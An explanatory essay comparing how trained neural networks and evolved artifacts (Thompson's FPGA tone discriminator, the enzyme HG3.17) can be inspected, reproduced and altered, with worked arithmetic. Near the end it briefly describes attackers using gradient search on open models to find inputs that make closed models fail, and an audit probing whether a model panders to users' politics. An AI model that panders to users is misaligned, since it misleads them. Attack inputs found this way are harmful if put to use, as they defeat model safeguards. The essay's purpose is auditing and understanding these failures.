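# White-box access, exact reproducibility and cheap intervention in trained neural networks compared with physical evolved artifacts

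## Trained networks, evolved artifacts and the opacity they share

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody chose by hand. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the program does a task well, such as spotting a tumour on a scan or continuing a piece of text. Trained networks often work very well, but the people who train them usually cannot explain how, because training never required them to work it out.

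Chemists have bred enzymes in the laboratory since the late 1980s, and engineers have bred electronic circuits on chips since the mid-1990s. Both groups make variants, test them and build the next round from the best. An evolved artifact is a device or molecule produced by this repeated variation and selection for performance, without a worked-out design. Trained networks also lack a worked-out design, so anyone who wants to know how one works faces much the same puzzle as someone with an evolved enzyme, but has better tools. An investigator can read every number in the network, repeat a computation exactly, and disable or change a part with little effort.

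### A network of three neurons

A network is built from neurons, small calculations that only loosely resemble brain cells. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (the lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describe the same steps). In a small example network, neurons A and B each receive two inputs, and neuron C receives their outputs and produces the network's answer. A and B use a widely used nonlinear function, the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. To keep the arithmetic short, C skips the nonlinear function and all three biases are zero.

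Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and the right answer is 2. A has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so it computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. B has weights 1 and −0.25, so it computes 1 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. C takes these two results as inputs and has weights 0.6 and 0.8, so it computes 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The network's output is therefore 1 instead of 2.

This calculation from input to output is a forward pass, and the three results along the way (1, 0.5 and 1) are activations. The activations depend on the input, while the six weights stay the same from one forward pass to the next until training changes them.

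Training needs a measure of error, or loss, such as the squared difference between the answer and the target, which here is (1 − 2)² = 1. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. At this point the error changes at a rate of −2 per unit of output, and C's first weight multiplies an activation of 1, so its gradient is −2 × 1 = −2. Raising that weight by 0.01 would lower the error by about 0.02. A's weights affect the output only through C's weight of 0.6, so their gradients are −2 × 0.6 × 1 = −1.2 and −2 × 0.6 × 2 = −2.4. Working back from the error to every weight in this way is called backpropagation.

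Training then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the gradient and η for the size of the step. With η at 0.05, one step does this:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
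| A, on input 1 | 0.50 | −1.2 | 0.56 |
| A, on input 2 | 0.25 | −2.4 | 0.37 |
| B, on input 1 | 1.00 | −1.6 | 1.08 |
| B, on input 2 | −0.25 | −3.2 | −0.09 |
| C, on A's output | 0.60 | −2.0 | 0.70 |
| C, on B's output | 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.85 |

A second forward pass with the new weights gives 1.675, and the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.11. Real training repeats the step many times over many examples, until the weights fit all of them reasonably well.

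### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a network built from the same sort of arithmetic. Such models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights, according to Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass takes in the text so far and yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the results by their sum.

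Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the vocabulary cut to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred runs of the network.

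Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it produces the same text every time from the same prompt, but that text tends to be dull and repetitive. Most systems therefore use sampling, which draws the token at random according to the probabilities. The software can adjust those probabilities by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10, the four words in the example are almost equally probable.

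The forward pass is plain arithmetic, and randomness enters only afterwards, when the software draws a token from the resulting probabilities. Two different replies to the same question can therefore come from identical computations up to the first token where the replies differ.

Developers train language models in the same way as the three neurons, but measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all", the error is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the error is about 2.53. Developers train the model first on enormous amounts of text and then on examples of instructions with good responses. Finally, they adjust the weights to favour the responses that people preferred.

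In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program that fits the basic ideas of a GPT-style language model into 200 lines of Python. *microgpt* (2026), written for a course, guides students through it. A student could understand all 200 lines and still have no idea how a large model's trained weights produce a particular sentence.

### Breeding circuits and enzymes

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip that a computer can rewire at will. He wrote each candidate circuit as a string of 1,800 bits that configured one corner of the chip, and he began with fifty random strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of two different tones in random order, and scored it by how far its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed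 unchanged into the next generation. The computer bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the fittest expected to have twice as many offspring as those in the middle. It usually spliced two parents together, and it flipped two or three bits at random in each child. Five thousand generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

Directed evolution puts enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, through a similar cycle, as the chemist Frances Arnold explained in her Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution* (2018). Chemists introduce random mutations into the gene for an existing enzyme and put the mutated genes into bacteria or yeast, which make the variant enzymes. They measure how well each variant does the desired job, and the best becomes the parent of the next round. A laboratory could test only a few thousand variants at a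 time, so Arnold's group looked for improvements one or two mutations away from each parent and let small gains build up. One of its targets was subtilisin E, a protein-cutting enzyme that loses most of its activity in a certain organic solvent. The evolved version worked as well in 60% solvent as its ancestor did in none, a 256-fold gain in activity. The helpful mutations were on loops around the site where the reaction happens, and the group could not explain what they did there.

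### Why they work without an explanation

Engineers can usually explain the things they build because of how they have to build them. Designing Thompson's circuit on paper, with full use of the physics of the silicon, would require coupled equations for every piece of metal and oxide in it, and Thompson points out that nobody can work like that. Engineers instead break a system into parts that they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and build up from them. Those restrictions make the design possible and also let another engineer understand it later. Artificial evolution can do without them because its test measures only the output. Arnold's rule for enzymes was "You get what you screen for", and the screens did not select for mechanisms that chemists could follow. Similarly, a loss function favours a tidy internal organisation only if it lowers the error.

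Training differs from breeding in that backpropagation calculates which way to push each weight before changing it, whereas mutations are blind and the experimenter finds out afterwards which ones helped. Strictly speaking, a trained network is therefore not an evolved artifact. But each calculation justifies only a small change to one weight, such as 0.06, at one step and given the current values of all the other weights. A complete list of these changes, covering billions of weights at every step, would record the network's history without explaining how it works.

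A working system is opaque when people lack a usable explanation of how it produces its behaviour. The term comes from an older discussion about computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its relevant elements, and essentially opaque if that person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues from these definitions that opacity can come in degrees. It depends on the person and the time, so a process can be more opaque to a novice than to an expert, and less opaque next year than now. A system also becomes less opaque as people's explanation of its behaviour becomes more complete or more accurate.

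The three-neuron network is at the easy end of this scale. After its one step of training, it can be fully explained for inputs that keep the totals in A and B positive. For those inputs, it multiplies the first input by 1.31 and the second by about 0.18, then adds the results.

What goes wrong on the way up to a large model? Søgaard tried to find out by taking models that people regard as transparent, such as small decision trees, and asking which typical features of neural networks would make them opaque. Nonlinear functions did not. Nor did continuous values, or internal variables with no assigned meaning. Sheer size did. He admits that he has no proof that size is the only cause, but he found no small model in the literature whose predictions experts could not explain. Cutting a large network down does not obviously help, since a method that removes 19 of every 20 weights from a network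 of a million still leaves 50,000. (How the training data led to these weights and not others is a separate puzzle, which Søgaard puts down to the order in which training presents the data.)

If a network is opaque because of its size, it can be opaque even when every step of a forward pass is visible. Søgaard notes that one could in theory print out all the steps. Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that someone with the weights and an image could trace the response of every neuron to the final classification and still not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributed. She finds the same gap in programs produced by artificial evolution, where people may know what class of algorithm they have without knowing the algorithm.

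On a literal reading of Humphreys, a complete printout might seem to end the opacity, since it shows every element. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation that people can use. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, includes a similar demand in his own definition, which concerns whether the responsible person can survey the steps "in a timely manner". Creel observes that checking each step of a long enough program could take more than a human lifetime. Simon and colleagues write that the central obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity and not opacity, but they use "opacity" to mean concealment, and their substantive position is close to Søgaard's.

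### The three advantages

White-box access is the ability to read a system's weights, activations and gradients. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Exact reproducibility means that repeating a computation under stated conditions gives the same result, bit for bit. Cheap intervention is the ability to change an input, an activation or a weight with little effort to see the effect.

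A system can allow inspection, exact repetition or intervention without allowing all three. A neuroscientist can study a recording of an animal's brain activity repeatedly, but she cannot alter a signal in the recording and watch the animal behave differently. With the live animal, she can silence a patch of brain and watch what happens, but she cannot run the same trial again without the silencing, because the animal is now a little more tired and may have learned something from the first attempt. A sealed pocket calculator repeats its sums exactly, but its workings cannot be seen. Someone with a trained network on their own computer can, at least in principle, read it, rerun it and change it. The researcher Chris Olah has compared this position favourably with the neuroscientist's.

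Simon and colleagues describe much the same advantages. Investigators can record every weight, activation and gradient, and can replicate and probe their experiments unusually easily. They also acknowledge that no unified scientific framework explains why or how neural networks perform as well as they do. Researchers could always attribute a missing explanation of an enzyme or an evolved circuit to poor access, but that reason is much weaker for a trained network. This leaves open how much of the missing explanation the three advantages can supply.

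## What could be seen, repeated and changed in evolved circuits and enzymes

Researchers studying evolved circuits and enzymes have always known the complete specification of what they study, which is 1,800 bits for Thompson's circuit and a chain of about 300 amino acids for the enzyme discussed below. They can also change the specification and see what happens. The difference from trained networks is therefore smaller than it first looks, and there was hardly any difference in the ability to switch off parts of the circuit.

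### A tone discriminator made of a hundred cells

Thompson's rewirable chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of 64 by 64 small logic cells. He used a 10-by-10 corner of it, so 18 of the 1,800 bits configured each cell. Those bits determined what the cell computed from its neighbours' signals and what it passed on to them.

The circuit had to distinguish two square-wave tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer could separate them easily with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed no clock and no outside components. A cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to measure times tens of thousands of times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

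The run's 250,000 tests took five seconds each, or about fourteen and a half days in total. Thompson's earlier attempts failed with a cruder score, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and logic 1. Scoring by average voltage worked better because it gave credit for partial progress.

Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output throughout. The best of the random starting circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit more or less copied its input, and by generation 1,100 it held a steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone while still copying the 10 kHz one. By generation 1,400 the output was instead mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd. The output looked perfect on the oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the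 last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

The odd waveforms arose because logic cells are analogue devices. Each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules that give the cells time to get there, but Thompson's scoring did not enforce those rules.

### Switching off cells

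Thompson could read the whole configuration of the final circuit. He traced every path through the wires and cells that could lead to the output, and found that about half of the circuit was not on any of these paths.

To find out which of the remaining cells mattered, he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit did as well as before, the program left the clamp in place and went on to another cell. In the end, there were 32 cells he could not clamp without harming performance. This is ablation, the same operation that researchers perform on neural networks.

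Some cells in one corner of the circuit had so little influence that clamping any one of them made no difference the program could detect above the noise, even with longer tests. Once the program had clamped all of them, the damage was obvious. Thompson finished the clamping by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after a new clamp in case it caused an occasional spike. With exact reproducibility he would not have had this problem, because any difference between two runs, however small, would have come from the clamp.

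Some of the 32 cells had no connecting path to the output. One of them computed a function but did not pass the result on, yet clamping it severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The 1,800 bits fully specified the chip's configuration but left out part of what made the circuit work. A trained network has no equivalent of these cells, because a neuron can affect the output only through the arithmetic in the program.

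Thompson also had no equivalent of a gradient. To learn how each of the 1,800 bits affected the score, he would have had to flip them one at a time and run 1,800 tests, which would take two and a half hours at five seconds each. Backpropagation gives comparable information for every weight in a network from one forward and one backward pass.

### A different corner and a warmer chip

The same configuration bits performed differently on different parts of the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population onto another 10-by-10 region, the circuit that had been the best scored about 7% worse, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or roughly seven hours of testing, performance was perfect again. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also got worse, but a different member did the job perfectly.

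The 7% loss was small, and the quick recovery suggests that the circuit's method did not depend entirely on one patch of silicon. But the loss shows that two copies of the same configuration can behave differently. Performance also fell on a second chip of the same type. A neural network behaves very nearly the same when its weights are copied to another computer, although the last digits of its computed values may differ from one graphics card to another.

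Temperature also affected the circuit. During evolution the chip's case had been at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly within that range. Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At either extreme, the output for one of the tones flickered briefly to the wrong voltage. The circuit's only time reference was the physics of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delay change with temperature.

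Even at a constant temperature in the original corner, no two tests were quite the same. In the first generation, the circuit with the constant output scored highest purely because of measurement noise.

### Looking for the timer

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a further analysis of the circuit in 1999. They first assumed, for the sake of argument, that every cell acted as an ordinary logic gate. This let them redraw the configuration as a logic diagram in three parts. Parts A and B contained loops through which a signal could come back to affect itself. Part C was built around another loop, which supplied the output.

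In some gates, such as AND and OR, a single input can determine the output. The diagram showed that whenever the circuit's input was high, a cascade of these gates cut all the loops in A and B. Both parts should therefore go still within 20 nanoseconds and stay still until the input dropped.

The two researchers then tried single pulses in place of continuous tones. A pulse from the 1 kHz tone lasted about 500 microseconds, and one from the 10 kHz tone about 50. The circuit sorted them correctly by length within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. This was very strange because, according to the diagram, nothing happened in the circuit during a pulse, yet the length of the pulse had left some trace there.

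The diagram might have been wrong, so the researchers measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change, and found that it fell to its idle level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to a pin where they could measure them. The extra wiring sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was sorting pulses correctly, and saw no activity. In case any activity was too brief to show up at the pin, they built a detector from two spare cells on the chip, which also found none.

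They next tried to reproduce the circuit somewhere easier to study. A software simulation, in which they varied the delays and stray capacitances extensively, never told the tones apart. Neither did a version that they built from separate small chips, copying the way the original chip makes its gates and the relative delays between them. Both copies agreed with the original that the circuit goes still during a pulse, but the ability to measure the pulse was missing. (Digital organisms and other artifacts that evolve inside a computer do not pose this problem, because the program is the real thing and not a model of it.)

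The two researchers also used the evolutionary record, going back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length, whereas its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not matter, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

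From this they could work out much of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, and parts B and C turn the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady output. They simulated B and C successfully. The puzzling unconnected cells all lay on or next to the paths that carry signals out of part A, and changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. Something in the silicon changes slowly during a pulse and determines how part A begins to oscillate, but they could not identify it. They ruled out heating and several other candidates, and guessed that an unknown stray capacitance was charging or discharging.

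Although nobody fully understood the circuit, Thompson and Layzell could still give a useful assurance about its long-term behaviour. A circuit with loops may run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour without warning, and a five-second test is very unlikely to reveal this. But this circuit's logic returns to the same still state each time the input goes high, at least a thousand times a second, so they concluded that such long-delayed misbehaviour was highly unlikely. Their argument is not conclusive, since the unknown timer evidently changes while the logic is still, and it does not cover heat or ageing.

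### From HG3 to HG3.17

The best enzyme for comparison is HG3, because chemists eventually explained much of its improvement. Researchers designed it on a computer by fitting a new active site, the pocket where the reaction happens, into an existing fungal protein. HG3 carries out the Kemp elimination, in which a base pulls a proton (a hydrogen nucleus) off a carbon atom and a ring in the molecule breaks open. Chemists use this reaction as a test case because it takes a single step and its product is coloured, so they can follow it by measuring how much light the solution absorbs.

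HG3 worked, but slowly. Blomberg and colleagues put it through 17 rounds of mutation and screening and obtained HG3.17, which differs from HG3 by 17 mutations. In their abstract, which Proteopedia reproduces, they reported that the evolved enzyme speeds up the reaction 600 million-fold. Such enzymes are usually compared by catalytic efficiency, which describes how fast an enzyme works when its substrate (starting material) is scarce. Blomberg and colleagues measured a rise in catalytic efficiency from 1,300 to 230,000 per molar per second.

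DNA sequencing easily gives all of HG3.17's amino acids, but finding out what the folded molecule does is difficult.

### What a crystal structure leaves out

The standard tool for seeing an enzyme's structure is X-ray crystallography. Chemists purify the enzyme, crystallize it, and pass X-rays through the crystal. They use the pattern of scattered rays to calculate where the electrons are, then fit a model of the atoms to the result. Blomberg and colleagues reached a resolution of 1.09 ångströms, which is shorter than most chemical bonds. The crystal often includes a transition-state analogue, a stable molecule that resembles the brief halfway stage of the reaction, so the structure shows how the enzyme binds its target.

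The X-ray map of an enzyme is an average over a huge number of molecules. If a side chain spends much of its time in each of two positions, both may appear in the map, but a position that only a few molecules adopt usually does not. Chemists tend to freeze their crystals to protect them from the X-rays, and freezing can push nearly all the molecules into one arrangement.

A frozen crystal of the evolved enzyme HG3.17 showed a single arrangement of the strands beside the active site. Otten, Pádua and colleagues (2020), in *How directed evolution reshapes energy landscapes in enzymes to boost catalysis*, also examined the enzyme in solution with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which picks up signals from individual atoms. Many of the signals came in pairs, so the enzyme had to exist in two forms. In one, part of the protein's backbone flips over and blocks the active site. About 5% of HG3.17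 was in this inactive form at 25 °C, and 42% at 40 °C. To crystallize this form, they had to work at 37 °C in an alkaline solution with calcium.

A similar gap appeared in an evolved enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Crystal structures of three successive mutants showed only that one loop beside the active site had become more mobile. In *Directed evolution of a beta‐lactamase samples a wide variety of conformational states*, Sun, Timmer and colleagues (2025) used NMR to study nine mutants and found far more varied behaviour.

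Crystals also take time to grow. In *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, Patsch, Schwander and colleagues (2024) saw crystals of their own evolved version of HG3 after 25 days and collected them after 41.

Simulation fills only part of the gap. HG3.17 carries out roughly 600 reactions a second under ideal conditions, so each takes more than a millisecond. In *Distal mutations enhance catalysis in designed enzymes by facilitating substrate binding*, Zarifi, Asthana and colleagues (2025) simulated this enzyme and its relatives on a timescale of microseconds, around a thousandth of the time one reaction takes. The switch between the active and inactive forms takes from several minutes to a few hours. Nobody has a complete record of one enzyme molecule carrying out one reaction, which would be the closest counterpart to the activations in a forward pass.

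### Testing variants by the thousand

Chemists can also learn about an enzyme by changing it. HG3 has 303 positions, and each could hold any of 19 other amino acids, so there are 5,757 possible single substitutions. Making and purifying that many enzymes one at a time would be impractical.

Deep mutational scanning tests them all together. Researchers make a pool of genes with one mutation each and put them into cells, so that each cell carries one variant. They sequence the pool to count the variants, then apply some test in which cells with a better enzyme multiply faster, or in which a machine sorts them by a visible signal. Then they sequence the pool again. A common score for a variant is

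score = log₂ [(variant's share after ÷ variant's share before) ÷ (original's share after ÷ original's share before)]

Suppose a variant rises from 0.02% of the pool to 0.08%, while the original enzyme rises from 1% to 2%. The variant's share has grown fourfold and the original's twofold, so the score is log₂(4 ÷ 2) = 1. A negative score means the mutation was harmful.

The method requires a link between an enzyme's activity and the fate of the cell that carries its gene. Where there is no convenient one, researchers have to keep the variants apart. Patsch and colleagues did this when they evolved HG3 again from the start. They calculated how each of the 5,757 possible substitutions would affect the protein's stability and discarded most of those that looked unpromising, leaving about 1,800 per round. They grew the cells in 96-well plates and measured how quickly the coloured product formed.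 The cultures needed a night and another 39 hours before measurement, although many plates can grow at once. A typical round produced five to ten helpful mutations, each improving activity by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

Researchers can also undo the mutations in an evolved enzyme one by one, which is close to what Thompson did with his clamps. *Directed evolution of a TNA polymerase identifies independent paths to fidelity* (2025) describes this for an enzyme that builds an artificial relative of DNA. Ten mutations were tested, and four of the five that contributed most were about 20 ångströms from the active site. Undoing the mutations showed which ones were important, but the researchers needed structures to suggest why.

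### Measuring how two mutations interact

Testing mutations one at a time can be misleading. When Otten and colleagues put one of HG3.17's mutations, M84C (methionine to cysteine at position 84), into the original HG3, it brought no benefit. Another, K50Q, improved activity only 1.5-fold. Together they raised catalytic efficiency tenfold, but a scan of single mutations in HG3 would have given no reason to single out this pair.

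A double-mutant cycle puts a number on this. It takes four enzymes: the original, one with mutation A, one with mutation B, and one with both. If the mutations act independently, their effects multiply. The interaction is the factor by which the double mutant departs from that expectation:

I = (k_AB × k_0) ÷ (k_A × k_B)

Here k_0 is the activity of the original and the other three belong to the mutants. A value of 1 means the mutations don't interact. A larger value means their combined effect on activity is greater than the product of their separate effects, and a smaller value means it is less. With HG3's activity set to 1, the figures above give I = (10 × 1) ÷ (1.5 × 1), or about 6.7. Chemists often convert this into an energy with the formula ΔΔG = −RT ln I, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At 25 °C, RT is 0.593 kilocalories per mole, so the interaction energy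 is about −1.1 kilocalories per mole. The minus sign means that the two mutations together lower the energy barrier by more than the sum of their separate effects.

In this case the structures supplied a reason. M84C puts a smaller amino acid at position 84, which lets a neighbouring side chain settle and helps hold the proton-removing base at the correct angle. K50Q adds a group that stabilizes the negative charge building up on the other side of the molecule. With K50Q alone, both the new group and the base still moved around.

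The same arithmetic works for groups of mutations. In an evolved enzyme that breaks carbon–carbon bonds, the mutations in the active site raised efficiency 3,600-fold, and the distant ones had no effect by themselves. Adding the distant mutations to the active-site ones raised efficiency another sixfold, according to *Distal mutations in a designed retro-aldolase alter loop dynamics*, so the interaction is 6.

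The drawback is that to measure every pair among the 17 mutations of HG3.17, chemists would have to make 154 enzymes: the original, 17 single mutants and 136 double mutants. Measuring every possible combination would take 131,072 enzymes.

### How much of HG3.17 chemists can explain

Broom, Rakotoharisoa and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble-based enzyme design can recapitulate the effects of laboratory directed evolution*, solved structures of HG3, three intermediates and HG3.17 without freezing the crystals. As the enzyme evolved, the new charge-stabilizing group at position 50 became more rigid, the active site was more often in the right shape before the substrate bound, and the entrance to the pocket widened.

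They then tested this explanation by building an enzyme with only the eight of the 17 mutations that seemed to produce these features. Most of the nine they left out were far from the active site. The resulting enzyme, HG4, was more than 700 times as efficient as HG3 and only about 20% less efficient than HG3.17. They would have been unlikely to choose the right eight mutations if their explanation were wrong, so this is strong evidence that they had understood most of the improvement.

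Zarifi and colleagues found that the mutations far from the active site barely changed its average structure, so crystal structures could not explain the mutations' effect. They then added sucrose to thicken the solution, which slows the movement of molecules into and out of the enzyme but should not affect the chemical step. The enzyme's sensitivity to thickness gives the proportion of bound substrate molecules that react before they escape. This was about 59% for the version with only the active-site mutations and close to 100% for HG3.17. Other measurements showed that a transition-state analogue also binds faster to HG3.17 than to the other version. The distant mutations seem to help the substrate enter the enzyme and probably help the product leave.

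In Zarifi and colleagues' figures for HG3, the distant mutations improved efficiency fourfold in a version that already had K50Q, but at most twofold once the rest of the active-site mutations were in place. The interaction is therefore 0.5 or less by the formula above, which suggests the opposite of the synergy they describe between the two groups of mutations.

The role of the group at position 50 is still under debate, according to *Evolution Enhances Kemp Eliminase Activity by Optimizing Oxyanion Stabilization and Conformational Flexibility* (2025). Patsch and colleagues evolved another enzyme from HG3 that is about as efficient as HG3.17. It has 16 mutations but shares only K50Q with HG3.17. It uses the same two catalytic groups and a similarly placed water molecule. Although the two enzymes work in the same general way, efficiency fell from over 150,000 to between 3,000 and 4,500 when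 the team combined the mutations of both.

HG3.17 is also much easier to explain now than it would have been to predict. When Broom and colleagues fitted the sequence of HG4 onto the protein backbone that the original designers had used, their program rated it as badly unstable, in large part because the backbone had shifted by about one ångström. They got good results with a set of slightly different backbones derived from crystals of HG3, but the program was fitting a sequence that they already knew to work. The review *Protein engineering* (2026) reports newer computational methods that raise activity by orders of magnitude without laboratory evolution, though the products are still generally less active than extensively evolved enzymes.

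### The same enzyme in three laboratories

Three laboratories found that the evolved enzyme HG3.17 is far better than HG3, but the size of the improvement, which is what needs explaining, varies almost fivefold between them. Blomberg and colleagues' figures imply an improvement of about 180-fold. Broom and colleagues measured 146 for HG3 and 126,000 for HG3.17, or about 860-fold. Patsch and colleagues measured 410 and 150,000, or about 370-fold.

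The last two laboratories used almost the same conditions (27 °C, neutral pH and 10% methanol). Their figures for HG3.17 agree within the stated errors, but their figures for HG3 differ nearly threefold, even though the stated errors are below 10%. The inactive form of the enzyme may explain some of this difference, since its amount depends on temperature and acidity and it changes back to the active form slowly. But only about a quarter of HG3 is inactive at 25 °C, so the inactive form cannot easily explain a threefold difference.

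The maximum speed of HG3 is even harder to measure, because the substrate does not dissolve well enough to saturate the enzyme. *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* gives 0.68 reactions per second, whereas Patsch and colleagues estimated 6.5 by fitting a model to the whole course of the reaction.

Chemists cannot repeat an enzyme assay exactly, because they cannot return every molecule to its starting position. One of Broom and colleagues' tests of HG3.17 used 200 microlitres of solution at 5 nanomolar, which contains about 600 billion enzyme molecules. Chemists instead run the assay several times and average the results, which works well for large effects but less well for a mutation that changes activity by a few per cent.

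### The three advantages side by side

| Advantage | Thompson's circuit | HG3.17 and similar enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | Partial. The configuration was fully readable, but it did not show how unconnected cells affected each other. Reading an internal signal meant adding wiring, which sometimes changed or stopped the circuit. No gradients. | Partial. The sequence is fully readable, and crystals give average atomic positions, sometimes after weeks of growth. Rare forms may need NMR or special crystals. No record of one molecule at work, and no gradients. |
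| Exact reproducibility | Absent. Every test was noisy. The best circuit lost about 7% in another region of the chip, and its response shifted with temperature. | Absent. Assays average over billions of molecules. Three laboratories measured efficiencies from 146 to 1,300 for HG3. |
| Cheap intervention | Largely present. Software could clamp any cell and retest the circuit in seconds, though small effects took minutes of watching. | Partial. Chemists can make almost any mutation and test thousands in parallel, but a batch takes days. Each change means making a new enzyme. |

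## White-box access: reading weights and activations

Thompson had to add wiring to read one signal inside his circuit, and the wiring sometimes stopped the circuit from working. Anyone with a trained network on their own computer can save every activation from a forward pass without disturbing the network. Many investigators do not have the network on their own computer, though, so what they can find out depends on which of its numbers they can get.

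### Grades of access

| Grade | What the investigator gets | What this makes it possible to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replies | How often the model does something, estimated from many samples |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | The probability of any particular reply |
| Activations | Numbers computed during a forward pass | Whether the network represents some piece of information, and where |
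| Gradients | The rate at which an output changes with each input, activation or weight | Which numbers matter most to an output, and which inputs might make the model fail |
| Weights | The whole network | All of the above, plus the effect of any change or further training |
| Training data and intermediate checkpoints | The material the model learned from, and copies saved during training | Where a behaviour came from and when it appeared |

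Access to a model's outputs alone is called black-box, access to its full weights is called white-box, and anything in between is usually called grey-box. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, documentation and other background. The boundaries between these categories are not settled. Casper, Kolt and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training a model on one's own examples) as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count most of it as grey-box.

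Even without weights or activations, access to output probabilities makes rare replies much easier to measure. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous reply 1 time in 10,000. An investigator who sees only replies needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With output probabilities, an investigator who knows which reply to look for can calculate its probability from a single forward pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

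Activations help with a different kind of question. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. The auditor could instead train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it. (The classifier might also just be too weak.)

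Gradients help attackers find inputs that make a model fail. With an image, an attacker can nudge every pixel in the direction that makes a mistake more likely. Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, but gradients can still narrow down which words to try. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Developers also use gradients to shape a model's behaviour.

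### The size of the record

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's documentation for a widely used family of models, the 70-billion-weight version has 80 layers, and each passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. Across all the layers, that is 655,360 numbers, or about 1.3 megabytes. Each layer also has 28,672 neurons, which add 2.3 million activations per token in total.

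The lists alone take up about 655 megabytes for an answer of 500 tokens. After roughly 107,000 tokens, they take up more space than the model. A full set of gradients adds 140 gigabytes for each example. Computers can easily store all this, and it is far more data than chemists have for HG3.17. But a person reading one weight per second would need about 2,200 years to read the whole model.

### Three features in two neurons

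Weights and activations would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented a single feature, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as any interpretable property that the neurons encode. Some neurons do, but this seems to be rare in large language models. One neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and people's names, as in an example from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

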